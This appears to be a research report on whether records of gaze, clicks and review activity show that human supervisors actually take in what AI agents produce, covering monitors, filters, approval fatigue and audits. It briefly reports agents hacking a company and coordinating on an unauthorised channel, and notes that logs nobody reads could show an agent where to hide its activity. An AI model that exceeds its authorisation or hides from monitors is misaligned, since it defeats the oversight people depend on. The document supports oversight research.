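The eye-tracking record may also be incomplete. Smith and colleagues recorded an average of 838 fixations on code in about 20 minutes, and 58% of all fixations were on code. If fixations elsewhere lasted as long as those on code, recorded fixations covered only about half of the session. The rest would include eye movements, blinks, looks away from the screen and lost data. The lack of a recorded fixation on a line is therefore weaker evidence that the person didn't look at it than it would be in a complete recording.

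A fixation on a faulty line is also hard to interpret, because the line may look normal. One of the bugs was in a line that released memory the program no longer needed. The line was a mistake only because that memory held a reference to a second block, which the program then had no way to release. The code that reserved the second block was in another file. Someone could read the faulty line correctly and still not realize that anything was wrong, which would be a failure of comprehension rather than of perception-level SA. Gaze should be more useful for items that are clear on their own, such as a test failure message in a log.

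### Reading without taking in the text

People can also move their eyes along a line without taking in the words. Readers normally pause and go back when a text gets difficult. Smith and colleagues summarise several studies in which readers' eye movements became less systematic and depended less on the text's content and complexity when their minds wandered.

A possible test for supervisors is therefore whether they slow down at the difficult parts. But a 2020 study by Myrthe Faber and colleagues found that the signs of inattention differ between tasks, so those that work for prose might not work for code or logs. An experienced supervisor who rightly skips routine entries could also seem inattentive.

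Smith and colleagues asked their programmers every five minutes what they had just been thinking about. In 91% of answers, they said they were focused on the task, and in under 2% they reported unrelated thoughts. There were too few lapses to compare with the eye movements. The programmers were earning $100 an hour to solve a puzzle in a quiet room, and some may not have admitted to daydreaming. Minds probably wander more during hours of reading routine logs, but that is an inference from the experience of airline pilots and others who monitor automation.

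Reading time is no better at showing whether someone has noticed a problem. Khojah and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which reviewers spent no longer on code with logical errors than on correct code.

### Students, short programs and large changes

Only one study in the table had a sample made up entirely of working professionals, and it did not test whether they found the errors. Studies comparing experts with novices tend to be small. *Visual Expertise in Code Reviews* (Hauser, Grabinger and colleagues, 2023) compared eight experts with 15 novices, and a study of people summarising code by Abid, Bryant and colleagues compared five experts with 13 novices.

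Eight of the 11 graduate students in the study by Smith and colleagues had worked in industry. Professionals can probably also look at a faulty line and miss the fault, since expert radiologists make similar errors. The exact patterns, such as how much of a file people initially scan, are much less likely to apply to professionals.

One reason is size. The professionals in the study by Khojah and colleagues spent about one second per line on the 25-line passage when it had no label, and about 2.5 seconds per line on a six-line passage. At those rates, a change of 2,000 lines would take 33 to 83 minutes of looking time. Many reviewers would probably skim instead. The files in that study also contained only new code, whereas a diff usually mixes added, deleted and altered lines.

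Gaze data could be more useful for finding missed errors in large changes than in short programs. Nearly everyone who reads a 20-line program looks at nearly every line, so gaze data does little to distinguish people who find the error from those who don't. In a 2,000-line change, a reviewer may never look at the faulty part, and a gaze record could show this. Studies of short programs may therefore underestimate what eye tracking can reveal about large reviews, though this remains to be tested.

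They may also underestimate how many errors people miss. In the studies by Uwano and Smith and their colleagues, participants knew there was an error to find. Someone who reviews hundreds of AI-written changes, most of them correct, has less reason to expect one and may miss more, as radiologists do when cancer is rare. The errors may also become harder to spot, since a slightly wrong statistical test is less obvious than a lion with feathers.

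### Dashboards and long logs

The experiments with dials and cockpit displays are a better guide to dashboards than these studies of code. Values on a dashboard change while staying in the same place, so a supervisor has to keep looking back at them. It again matters how long ago the supervisor last looked at a value and whether they have looked since it changed.

A live log has to be read like text, but it keeps changing like a dashboard. Suppose it adds 20 lines a second to a window that shows 50. Each line stays visible for 2.5 seconds, which is long enough for seven or eight fixations, so a person can look directly at no more than about 15% of the lines. Colour or an unusual shape may draw their eyes to an important line, but an error in ordinary text could easily pass unread. To find out whether it did, the tracking software would have to record where each line was on the screen at each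 moment.

Supervisors can search a finished log, and with 10,000 lines they usually have to, because reading them all at one second per line would take nearly three hours. A supervisor who searches for "error" sees only the lines that match. If the critical entry uses a different word, it never appears on the screen, and only the search term explains why the supervisor didn't look at it.

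## Can clicks, scrolling and time on screen stand in for gaze?

A search term is one of several things that software can save without a camera. Few workplaces will put eye trackers on the people who review code and logs, but review tools can record what someone opened and for how long. Such an interaction record is a coarser kind of attention trace than a gaze record. Most of its signals imitate a gaze measure:

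| Signal | Gaze measure it imitates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a file or expanding a collapsed section | Any fixation on the area | Whether the person looked at the part that mattered |
| Scrolling an item into view | Time to first fixation | The delay before the first look, if there was one |
| Time in view | Dwell time | Which of the visible lines the person read |
| Pointer position | Position of a fixation | Where the eyes go while the pointer rests |
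| Order of visits | Scan pattern and neglect latency | Looks from one part of the screen to another |
| Search terms | None, though they show what the person wanted to find | Whether the person read the results |

Clicks, scrolling and time on screen are better evidence that someone didn't look at a line than that they did. Nobody can look at a line that never appeared on their screen. If it did appear, they looked at it for at most as long as it was visible, and possibly not at all.

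### Does the pointer follow the eyes?

Of these signals, only the pointer could show where on the screen someone is looking. *No Clicks, No Problem* (Huang, White and Dumais, 2011) reported that pointer position was closely related to gaze, especially on pages of search results. *User See, User Point* (Huang, White and Buscher, 2012) then examined when the two differ, using eye tracking with 36 people who each did 32 web search tasks. The last column below converts the distances to degrees at the study's scale, where 16 pixels cover half a degree.

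| What the pointer was doing | Share of time | Median distance from gaze | In degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting for at least a second | 58.8% | 233 pixels | 7.3° |
| Moving while the person examined the page | 32.9% | 167 pixels | 5.2° |
| Following the text as the person read | 2.5% | 150 pixels | 4.7° |
| Moving in the second before a click | 5.7% | 77 pixels | 2.4° |
| Clicking | – | 74 pixels | 2.3° |

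Even at the moment of a click, the gap between pointer and gaze was more than four times the error of an ordinary laboratory eye tracker. Pointer use also varied between people, with one person leaving the pointer resting 29% of the time and another 79%.

The pointer also lagged behind the eyes. Its position best matched where the person had been looking 700 milliseconds, or about two fixations, earlier. Huang and colleagues built a model that took into account later pointer positions, the time since the pointer last moved and the time since the page loaded. The model reduced the typical error from 237 to 181 pixels, which is still almost 6 degrees. That might be accurate enough to tell whether someone was looking at the top or bottom of a page, but not which line they were looking at.

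Interaction records have done better at coarser tasks. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Hauger and colleagues that predicted with 79% accuracy which paragraph people were reading on pages about the game of Go. They also cite earlier work by Buscher in which software inferred people's interests from their scrolling and what was on the screen, then used those inferences to improve their searches. This method could work as well as gaze data for that purpose, but someone interested in a page can still miss a particular line on it.

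These studies used web pages, so their findings may not apply to logs and code. Reviewers who scroll with the keyboard may hardly touch the mouse. Their records would then resemble the first row of the table, where the pointer is least informative about gaze.

### Webcam eye tracking

A laptop's webcam can estimate gaze more directly. WebGazer, a free program that runs in a browser, continually recalibrates by assuming that people look where they click and move the mouse. Its developers reported an average error of 4.17 degrees, and *Online eye tracking and real-time sentence processing* cites a separate test that found 4.16 degrees. Serrano-Carot, Angele and colleagues (2026), in *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading*, calculate that an error of this size puts the recorded gaze more than 12 letters from the true position in 20-point text.

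*Systematic Performance Evaluation of WebGazer Webcam-Based Eye Tracking* (Psarra, Krassanakis and Kesidis, 2026) reports much larger errors from a test of the program's 2016 version with 20 people on one laptop. The average error ranged from 9.8 to 13.7 degrees, depending on the settings. With the study's standard settings, WebGazer missed the target by 1,009 pixels, or 7.6 centimetres on a screen 28.8 centimetres wide. A program that always reported the centre of the screen would miss by about 9 centimetres if the targets were spread evenly, so WebGazer did only a little better.

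Newer systems are more accurate. *Deep learning models for webcam eye tracking in online experiments* reports errors of 2.4 to 3.7 degrees. Kaduk, Goeke and colleagues (2023) measured an error of 1.4 degrees for Labvanced, a paid platform, in *Webcam eye tracking close to laboratory standards*. Some of these researchers work for a company, and the tasks did not include reading. The table shows how such errors would affect the log described earlier, in which each line is about half a degree high.

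| System | Average error | Lines of the log, if the error is vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tracker | About 0.5° | 1 |
| Labvanced | 1.4° | 3 |
| Deep-learning models | 2.4–3.7° | 5–7 |
| WebGazer, earlier tests | About 4.2° | 8 |
| WebGazer, 2026 laptop test | 9.8–13.7° | 20–27 |

Serrano-Carot and colleagues tested Labvanced on reading by recording 42 people with a webcam and a laboratory tracker at the same time. They made the letters about 1.5 degrees wide to allow for the webcam's error. People skipped about a fifth of the target words on first reading according to the laboratory tracker, but about half according to the webcam. A supervisor judged by the webcam would seem to have missed many words they had looked at.

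Both trackers did record longer average looks at rare words than at common ones. Webcams can therefore reveal average differences across many people and sentences, even when they can't show whether one person looked at a particular word. They also tend to work in studies that divide the screen into halves or quarters. So a webcam might show which of four large dashboard panels someone was watching, but not which log entry they read.

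### What code-review records show

Code-review tools usually list the changed files in alphabetical order, and reviewers tend to start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests (sets of proposed changes) from 138 Java projects. Files shown earlier received more comments, after allowing for the size of the change, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test. The correlation between position and comments was weak, at −0.20.

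To find out whether a file's position affects what reviewers notice, Fregnan and colleagues asked 106 people to review five short files. They planted one defect in the first file and a different one in the last, without telling the reviewers, and swapped the two files for about half of the reviewers. One defect was an unchecked case in a condition, and the other was a missing "break" statement.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
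|---|---|---|
| Unchecked case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference was statistically significant only for the unchecked case, where coming last reduced the odds of finding the defect by 64%. The software also recorded which files were on screen. The first file was in view for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1 minutes.

This gap appeared whichever defect was in the first file, but only one of the defects became clearly harder to find. Time in view therefore reflected file order better than it reflected what people found. Reviewers may not have spent all of the extra time reading, since the first file is on the screen while they are still getting started.

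Over a project's history, the link between position and missed errors looks smaller. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects in *Does Order Matter?*. The share of files later involved in bug fixes rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for those in position 30. Less attention to later files could explain this, but files late in the alphabet may also differ in other ways, and only large pull requests have a thirtieth file.

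With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that a given file received a comment fell by about 8.7%. At that rate, the odds for a file in a ten-file request are about half those in a two-file request. But files with more comments were no less likely to be involved in later bug fixes. Reviewers probably comment most on complicated code, which is also more likely to need fixing, so this doesn't show that comments are useless. Rahman and colleagues point out that a file may have no comments because it is correct, because someone read it silently, or because everyone overlooked it.

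The order of comments can hint at the order in which people read. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) looks for evidence that reviewers follow orders other than the alphabetical one, such as starting with the largest change. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Bouraffa and colleagues in which 44.6% of reviewers departed from alphabetical order. But reviewers may not comment in the order they read, because they may read everything before writing anything.

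### Do fast reviewers miss more?

The evidence on speed is mixed. The gaze studies of code reviewers showed that a quick first scan can reflect either haste or skill. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, total review time did not predict whether people found either defect. But the researchers had excluded anyone who spent less than ten minutes and left no remarks, so the data contained few of the hastiest reviews.

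Review speed is more informative when it is too high for reading. If someone approves a 2,000-line change two minutes after opening it, that is about 17 lines a second, far more than the eyes can fixate. The reviewer can't have looked directly at most of the lines unless they had already read them elsewhere. Forty minutes would be long enough to read much of the change, but wouldn't show that the reviewer had done so.

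### Approving and interrupting AI agents

Many AI agents that write and run code ask for permission before they act, and users' answers are another kind of record. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The company suggests that many people approve individual commands by reflex, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

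The approval rate alone can't show how carefully people read. If 97% of the commands are harmless, someone who reads every one carefully should approve about 97% of them. People may also reject plans more often because they want something different, not because they read plans more carefully.

A seeded item provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the drop, but testers who approve quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests.

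The result shows that an approval is poor evidence that someone noticed a danger, but not how many testers failed to read the command. Some may have read it without realising it was dangerous, and others may have thought nothing could go wrong in a study environment. The company also published the result to support replacing most approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. As that check becomes the default, there will be fewer human approvals to study.

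Interruptions are a different sign of supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic interprets as a sign of active monitoring.

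That is plausible, since someone who interrupts an agent to correct it has usually noticed something. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases). In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which they could notice without reading its work closely. People who approve each action have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse the action instead. In the 91% of turns without an interruption, the record doesn't show whether the user had read everything and was satisfied or had left the room.

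### Ninety seconds with a file

Suppose Ana, the supervisor in the earlier example, opens a 120-line log and keeps it on screen for 90 seconds before approving the AI system's experiment. Line 70 records that the system dropped a fifth of the test data. Her window shows 40 lines at a time, and line 70 is visible for 20 seconds.

If she reads at 1 to 2.5 seconds per line, the range from the earlier study of professional reviewers, she can read between 8 and 20 lines in those 20 seconds. If she picked them at random from the 40 on her screen, the chance that they included line 70 would be between 20% and 50%. In practice she would not pick at random, and the record is consistent with many states of mind:

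| What Ana may have been doing | Did she perceive line 70? | What else could help to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading line 70 and deciding that the loss didn't matter | Yes | Her answer to a question about the data |
| Moving her eyes along line 70 while thinking about lunch | Probably not | Her answer to the same question |
| Reading the lines around it | Probably not | A comment on one of those lines |
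| Skimming for the word "error" | Probably not | A search for that word shortly before |
| Comparing the log with a file on a second screen | Perhaps | Activity in the other file at the same time |
| Still thinking about the previous file | Probably not | A quick return to that file |
| Talking to someone at her desk | No | A long period without scrolling, though careful reading can look the same |

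An eye tracker could tell some of these cases apart, such as reading the lines around line 70 and talking to someone. It couldn't reliably tell the first two apart, because her eyes pass over the line in both.

### What the record leaves out

Software can try to exclude idle time by pausing the timer when nobody has touched the mouse or keyboard for a set period. If that period is too short, the software discards real reading time, since people in the web-search study left the pointer still most of the time. If it is too long, the software counts time as attention after the user has left.

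A record can also make an attentive supervisor seem negligent. Someone may read a downloaded log in a text editor, or a diff in a terminal, while the review tool records it as unopened. Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap in its own data, because a customer's staff may later review an agent's work where the company can't see them do it. Combining records from several tools would help, but they would still miss a supervisor who knew about line 70 only because a colleague had said "the run dropped a fifth of the test data".

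When a supervisor reads an AI summary, records of what she opened and read can understate or overstate what she perceived. Suppose Ana reads a summary of a log instead of the log. If the summary mentions the lost data reported on line 70, she may know about it even though the record shows she never opened the log. If the summary leaves it out, she can read every word and still have no chance of perceiving the critical item. To tell these cases apart, the record has to include the text of the summary she saw, because a new summary of the same log might mention different things.

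## Would attention records show whether supervisors of AI research attend to what matters?

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 on human oversight of AI agents found no study that recorded which parts of research logs supervisors looked at. The closest study the search found used short programming tasks, not research. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings, and that most earlier work is conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks.

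### Checking an agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to do six small Python tasks with an AI coding agent. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze, and software logged what they typed, ran and opened. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that the code still passed the tests supplied with the task. For example, a function that added up a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

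Participants left 43 of 71 silent defects in the code. In 79% of these failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| What the participant did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as by rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
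| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

The first three rows account for 34 of the 43 failures. In these attempts, participants never produced the output that would have revealed the defect, such as a charge and an equal refund that failed to cancel out. No attention record could show whether they looked at that output, because it didn't exist. They could still have found the defect by reading the code, but Dissanayake and colleagues report eye movements for whole tasks, not for the faulty lines.

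These whole-task measures did not reliably distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. Across all 71 attempts, people made fewer fixations per minute when they fixed the defect (147) than when they didn't (167). But the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and not the other made about seven more fixations per minute on the task where they succeeded. The first comparison mixes differences between people with differences between attempts, which may be why the two results point in opposite directions.

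Time was more informative. Successful attempts took 10.8 minutes on average and unsuccessful ones 5.8, although people must have spent some of the extra time fixing the defect. People also went without typing for 62% of the time in successful attempts, compared with about 43% in unsuccessful ones. This is consistent with careful reading, but an idle timer could discard the time spent not typing.

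### More than anyone can read

Supervisors at AI companies have far more to check than one function. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures about its own research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August, and monitoring software analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. Reading a billion decisions at one second each would take about 278,000 hours, or a month's full-time work for more than 1,700 people.

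Understanding even a single incident can take a lot of reading. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated the attack on a message board that nobody had authorised. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand how the agents had behaved. If all three had read for eight hours on each of those days, at ten seconds a message, they would have read about 52,000 messages. One supervisor would need more than three working weeks to read that many.

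Supervisors also have to divide their time. OpenAI says its researchers often run coding agents in several sessions at once. And the agents do more between checks. Anthropic found that its longest Claude Code sessions ran for over 45 minutes before stopping, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month. The company kept up by letting more pull requests skip human review.

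This did not obviously lower quality, since the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, so the figure may not reflect faults that nobody has found.

With this much material, even a supervisor who chooses perfectly will open only a tiny fraction of the items, so the overall share opened is almost meaningless. A useful measure has to focus on critical items.

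### A test with 200 items

In an invented example, AI agents produce 200 items in one week for Ana to supervise, including logs, diffs and short reports. The testers decide beforehand that ten of them are critical. Some contain planted errors, and others contain real problems that another team has already found. Software records an item as opened only if the part that matters appeared on Ana's screen. At the end of the week, the testers ask her about all ten critical items, and about some made-up problems to see how often she guesses.

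| | Critical | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Not opened | 4 | 136 | 140 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Ana can report four of the six critical items she opened and none of those she didn't open. This gives three numbers:

Exposure to critical items = 6/10 = 60%

Exposure to other items = 54/190 = 28%

Share perceived once opened = 4/6 = 67%

The 60% means that Ana did not read four of the ten critical items in this tool. The testers can act on this result more safely than on the other two, because they can name the four items and find out why she skipped them. Perhaps the titles looked routine, or the items were at the bottom of a long list. The testers could then change the list or send such items to a second person. With only ten items, though, the 60% is a poor estimate of how Ana would do in other weeks. Her long-run figure could plausibly be from 31% to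 83%.

Ana opened 60% of the critical items but only 28% of the others. Someone who opened 60 items at random would open three critical ones on average, and six or more, as she did, only about 4% of the time. So something probably guided Ana towards the critical items. It may have been her judgement, or the tool may have marked some of them with a warning. To find out, the testers could remove any warnings or ask her why she opened each item.

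The 67% is the least certain of the three because it rests on six items. Its plausible range, 30% to 90%, is too wide to rank Ana against a colleague. Twenty supervisors with the same results would have opened 120 critical items and reported 80, which would narrow the range for the team to about 58% to 74% if each item counts as a separate test. The record also doesn't show why Ana couldn't report the other two items she opened.

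Ana opened six of the ten critical items and perceived four. If she had opened all ten and perceived them at the same rate, she would have caught between six and seven. If she had perceived every item she opened, she would have caught six. In this example, getting the right items in front of her would help about as much as getting her to read them better, which a detection score of 40% wouldn't show by itself.

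### Finding what nobody opened

The best argument for interaction records is that they can identify neglected items without anyone having to recall what they read. Even crude records of reviews can show where human attention may be missing. In a sample of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone but their creator.

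People may have read some of these without leaving a record, and the figure excludes any checking the creators did themselves. A record of which files people opened would capture some of what the figure misses.

However, a low figure doesn't always mean poor supervision. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners tend to step back as their confidence in an agent grows. One said that following an agent too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". If the agent is reliable and the work matters little, opening fewer logs is sensible. The sampling models discussed earlier can't determine how much checking is enough, because the failure rates and costs they require are mostly guesses for AI agents.

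### Critical items that nobody could list

Ana's testers knew which ten items were critical, but in real work people may learn this only after something has gone wrong. They can then look up who opened the item, but a warning that seems obvious afterwards may have looked like any of hundreds of harmless lines at the time. The hindsight problem that Dekker raised about situation awareness applies to these records too.

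The critical information may also be spread across several items. Suppose one log shows an agent reading a password file, a second shows it sending a message to another agent, and a third shows the other agent logging in to a server. Each entry might have an innocent explanation, but together they suggest a break-in. If Ana had the same 40% chance of perceiving each entry, independently of the others, she would perceive all three about 6% of the time. She would then still have to connect them, which requires comprehension as well as perception.

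Dividing the work between several people could make the records look better while making the problem harder to spot. If three supervisors each open one of the logs, the team's exposure to critical items is 100%, but nobody has seen the pattern. For signs like these, it would be better to treat the whole set as one critical item and count it as seen only if one person saw every part or the team put the parts together.

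In the programming study, evidence of a defect didn't exist until someone ran the right test. An interaction record can include the tests that people run, and Dissanayake and colleagues used the tests as part of theirs. But someone then has to judge whether each test could have revealed the defect, which the researchers could do because they had planted the defects themselves.

### What an AI filter leaves out

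Human reviewers at Anthropic see most of what AI agents do only if software selects it. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every agent action before it takes effect. A second system examines transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those go to people.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that one or two in every 1,000 transcripts are flagged. Together, these figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so about one in every one to two million reaches a human reviewer through flagging. Researchers also see some of the work of the agents they run, so the agents get more human attention than this.

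One full-time reviewer could spend 48 minutes on each of the 50 cases. That reviewer's attention record might be flawless and would still show nothing about whether the filter had passed on the right cases. The full chain is

P(perceived) = P(filter passes the item on) × P(opened, if passed on) × P(perceived, if opened)

An attention record covers the second step and, less reliably, the third. The first step can matter more than either. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that an automated reviewer now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code. In a test on past incidents, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. Those bugs had escaped the checks in use at the time, so they were probably harder to catch than average. But if a filter passed on only a third of critical items and Ana then did as well as in the example, she would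 perceive about 13% of them. Even if she read perfectly, she would perceive only 33%.

Summaries also filter what a supervisor can perceive. In the earlier example, Ana had no chance to learn of the lost data because the summary left out line 70. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that researchers increasingly depend on AI models "even to perceive the world". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes him as evidence that human oversight is weakening. His description implies that software now does part of what used to be the supervisor's Level 1 task.

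Testers can place seeded items where the agents produce their work, before any filter or summary, rather than directly in the supervisor's queue. If an item is missed, they can then tell whether the filter dropped it, the supervisor didn't open it, or the supervisor opened it but didn't take it in.

Researchers have begun to test the filters separately. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether monitors can find important choices an agent made during a long task without telling its user, and whether they can point to the evidence. A monitor that does well on such tests would give the supervisor a better list of what to read, but it can't show what the supervisor then takes in.

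### How drivers adapt to attention checks

Cars are a useful precedent because carmakers already measure drivers' attention to enforce it. From 2024, the EU's General Safety Regulation phases in a requirement for new cars to have a system that warns distracted drivers. Many partially automated cars, which steer and control their speed but need a driver to supervise them, also remind the driver to pay attention. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding windows of opportunity* that no such system can tell what a driver is thinking. It can only infer engagement from behaviour, such as where the driver looks or whether their hands are on the wheel.

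Mueller and colleagues followed 14 drivers who were new to partial automation for a month as they used Tesla's Autopilot. At the time, Autopilot measured attention by the small forces of a driver's hands on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it displayed an icon and a flashing light, then added tones, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Drivers could stop the sequence by nudging the wheel.

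The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied drivers using partial automation systems. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that first reminders became 26% more frequent per 1,000 miles between the first and fourth weeks, while escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to respond to the first reminder before the warnings escalated. Around the time of the reminders, they also spent more time looking away from the road or doing something else.

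David Harkey, the institute's president, said drivers had learned that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", but anyone who counted only the escalated warnings would have concluded that the drivers were becoming more attentive. The sensor also made the opposite error, since about half of the 3,858 reminders came while a driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

The study was small, and one driver caused 12 of its 16 lockouts. A camera that tracks gaze would also be harder to fool while looking away from the road. But even a more accurate sensor can't make drivers think about what they see. In the earlier test-track experiments, drivers had their eyes on the road, partly because of reminders, and 28% of them still hit the obstacle.

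We can only infer that supervisors of AI research would adapt in the same way, but doing so would take little effort. Suppose a review tool won't accept an approval until each log has been open for 30 seconds. Supervisors could open a log, answer a message, and come back to approve it. Ana's exposure to critical items might rise from 60% to 100% while she could still report only four. The share of opened items that she perceived would then fall from 67% to 40%. An organisation that tracked only exposure would see a great improvement, and would have to ask her questions as well to find out that she perceived no more than before.

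### When measurement makes people more careful

Being measured can also make people check more thoroughly. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias.

Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through the session, so everyone learned which of their first three solutions had failed. In the second half, participants recognised the silent defect in 54% of attempts, up from 31% in the first, and fixed 51% of the defects, up from 28%. A tool that counted checks would have missed this improvement, because about nine in ten attempts included extra checks in both halves.

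The participants may simply have got used to the tasks. One also said that failing a task had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Supervisors who know about seeded items might also watch for traps and do better in the test than in ordinary work.

Extra care may not last long either. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people had tasks in the second order, so the size of the difference is very uncertain, but the result fits what happens to drivers and pilots whose automation usually works.

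The two kinds of evidence suggest that organisations should be careful about what they reward. Drivers learned to nudge the wheel because Autopilot required it, while the programmers checked better after getting feedback about defects they had missed. Feedback on critical items, rather than on minutes spent reading, would give supervisors more reason to look for problems and less reason to keep files open.

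### Staff privacy

Recording supervisors' attention is also surveillance of employees. Even a log of opened files can reveal when someone takes breaks and how fast they work. Gaze equipment collects much more. The glasses in the programming study recorded video of whatever was in front of the wearer and tried to measure the wearer's pulse. In an office, such video would include colleagues and confidential screens.

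Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a record of what a named employee opened or looked at is personal data. The employer needs a lawful reason to collect it and may collect only what its purpose requires. European data-protection authorities doubt that consent is usually a valid reason at work, because staff may not feel free to refuse. The EU's rules for cars are stricter about storage, since the General Safety Regulation requires distraction-warning systems to delete their data immediately after processing it. Measuring supervision over weeks would require keeping the data for longer.

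US law generally leaves employers more freedom. New York State, for example, requires private employers that monitor email and internet use to tell new staff in writing, but this requirement doesn't limit how much they record.

Attention records can provide much of their benefit with little personal data. A tool can find critical items that nobody opened by counting each item's readers without recording names, although in a team of three a count may still identify people. Testers, however, need a supervisor's individual answers to measure what that person perceived. They could report results for the team, let individuals see their own, and keep both out of performance reviews. These limits would also reduce the incentive to game the record.

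The record also needs protection from the AI agents, because a list of logs that nobody reads would show a misbehaving agent where to hide its activity.

### Testing detection and understanding instead

Some researchers would rather test supervisors or oversight systems directly than record attention. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues for "oversight red-teaming", in which an organisation directs an AI system to subvert the organisation's research, for example by sabotaging experiments, to see whether its oversight catches the attempt. This is a large-scale version of a seeded item, and it can test the whole chain from the agent to the supervisor, but only for kinds of sabotage that someone thought to try. Bodkin and colleagues read the proposal as mainly a test of automated oversight, not of what people understand.

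Bodkin and colleagues want evidence of that understanding. They object that the measures AI companies publish, such as how often people intervene in an agent's work, don't show it. A researcher who hasn't understood the code may still intervene because a result looks wrong. Bodkin and colleagues build on a proposal by Lin and colleagues to periodically check what people understand without AI help.

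In their version, independent auditors select a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. The researchers may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They get little notice, so they can't learn the material just for the meeting. The team passes if at least one person understands each important part. Otherwise, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the team meets this standard.

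An audit of this kind is a probe with a long delay. It tests comprehension more than perception, and researchers may have forgotten things they knew when they approved the work. It also takes far longer than reading a log file. Bodkin and colleagues give 90 minutes as an example of a maximum length, and the auditors have to prepare as well. They therefore propose to audit a sample. If a share *f* of all contributions would fail, the number of random audits needed to find at least one failure with probability *d* is

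n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f)

A 99% chance of finding at least one failure would require 17 audits if a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, but 90 if one in 20 would. At 90 minutes each, 90 audits would take 135 hours of meetings.

Attention records could reduce the number of audits needed to find a failure. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that auditors use automated signs of missing human review to help choose what to audit. Suppose 5% of all contributions would fail an audit, but 25% of those with files that nobody opened would. To be 99% sure of finding a failure, auditors would need 17 audits if they chose only from that group, compared with 90 if they chose from all contributions. These rates are invented, and no study found in the search has measured how well unopened files predict a failed audit.

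The same choice would distort any estimate of how common failures are, because the auditors would be looking where they expect failures. Bodkin and colleagues recommend selecting some audits at random so that auditors can follow the trend. Random selection also catches contributions whose files nobody understood, even though everyone opened them.
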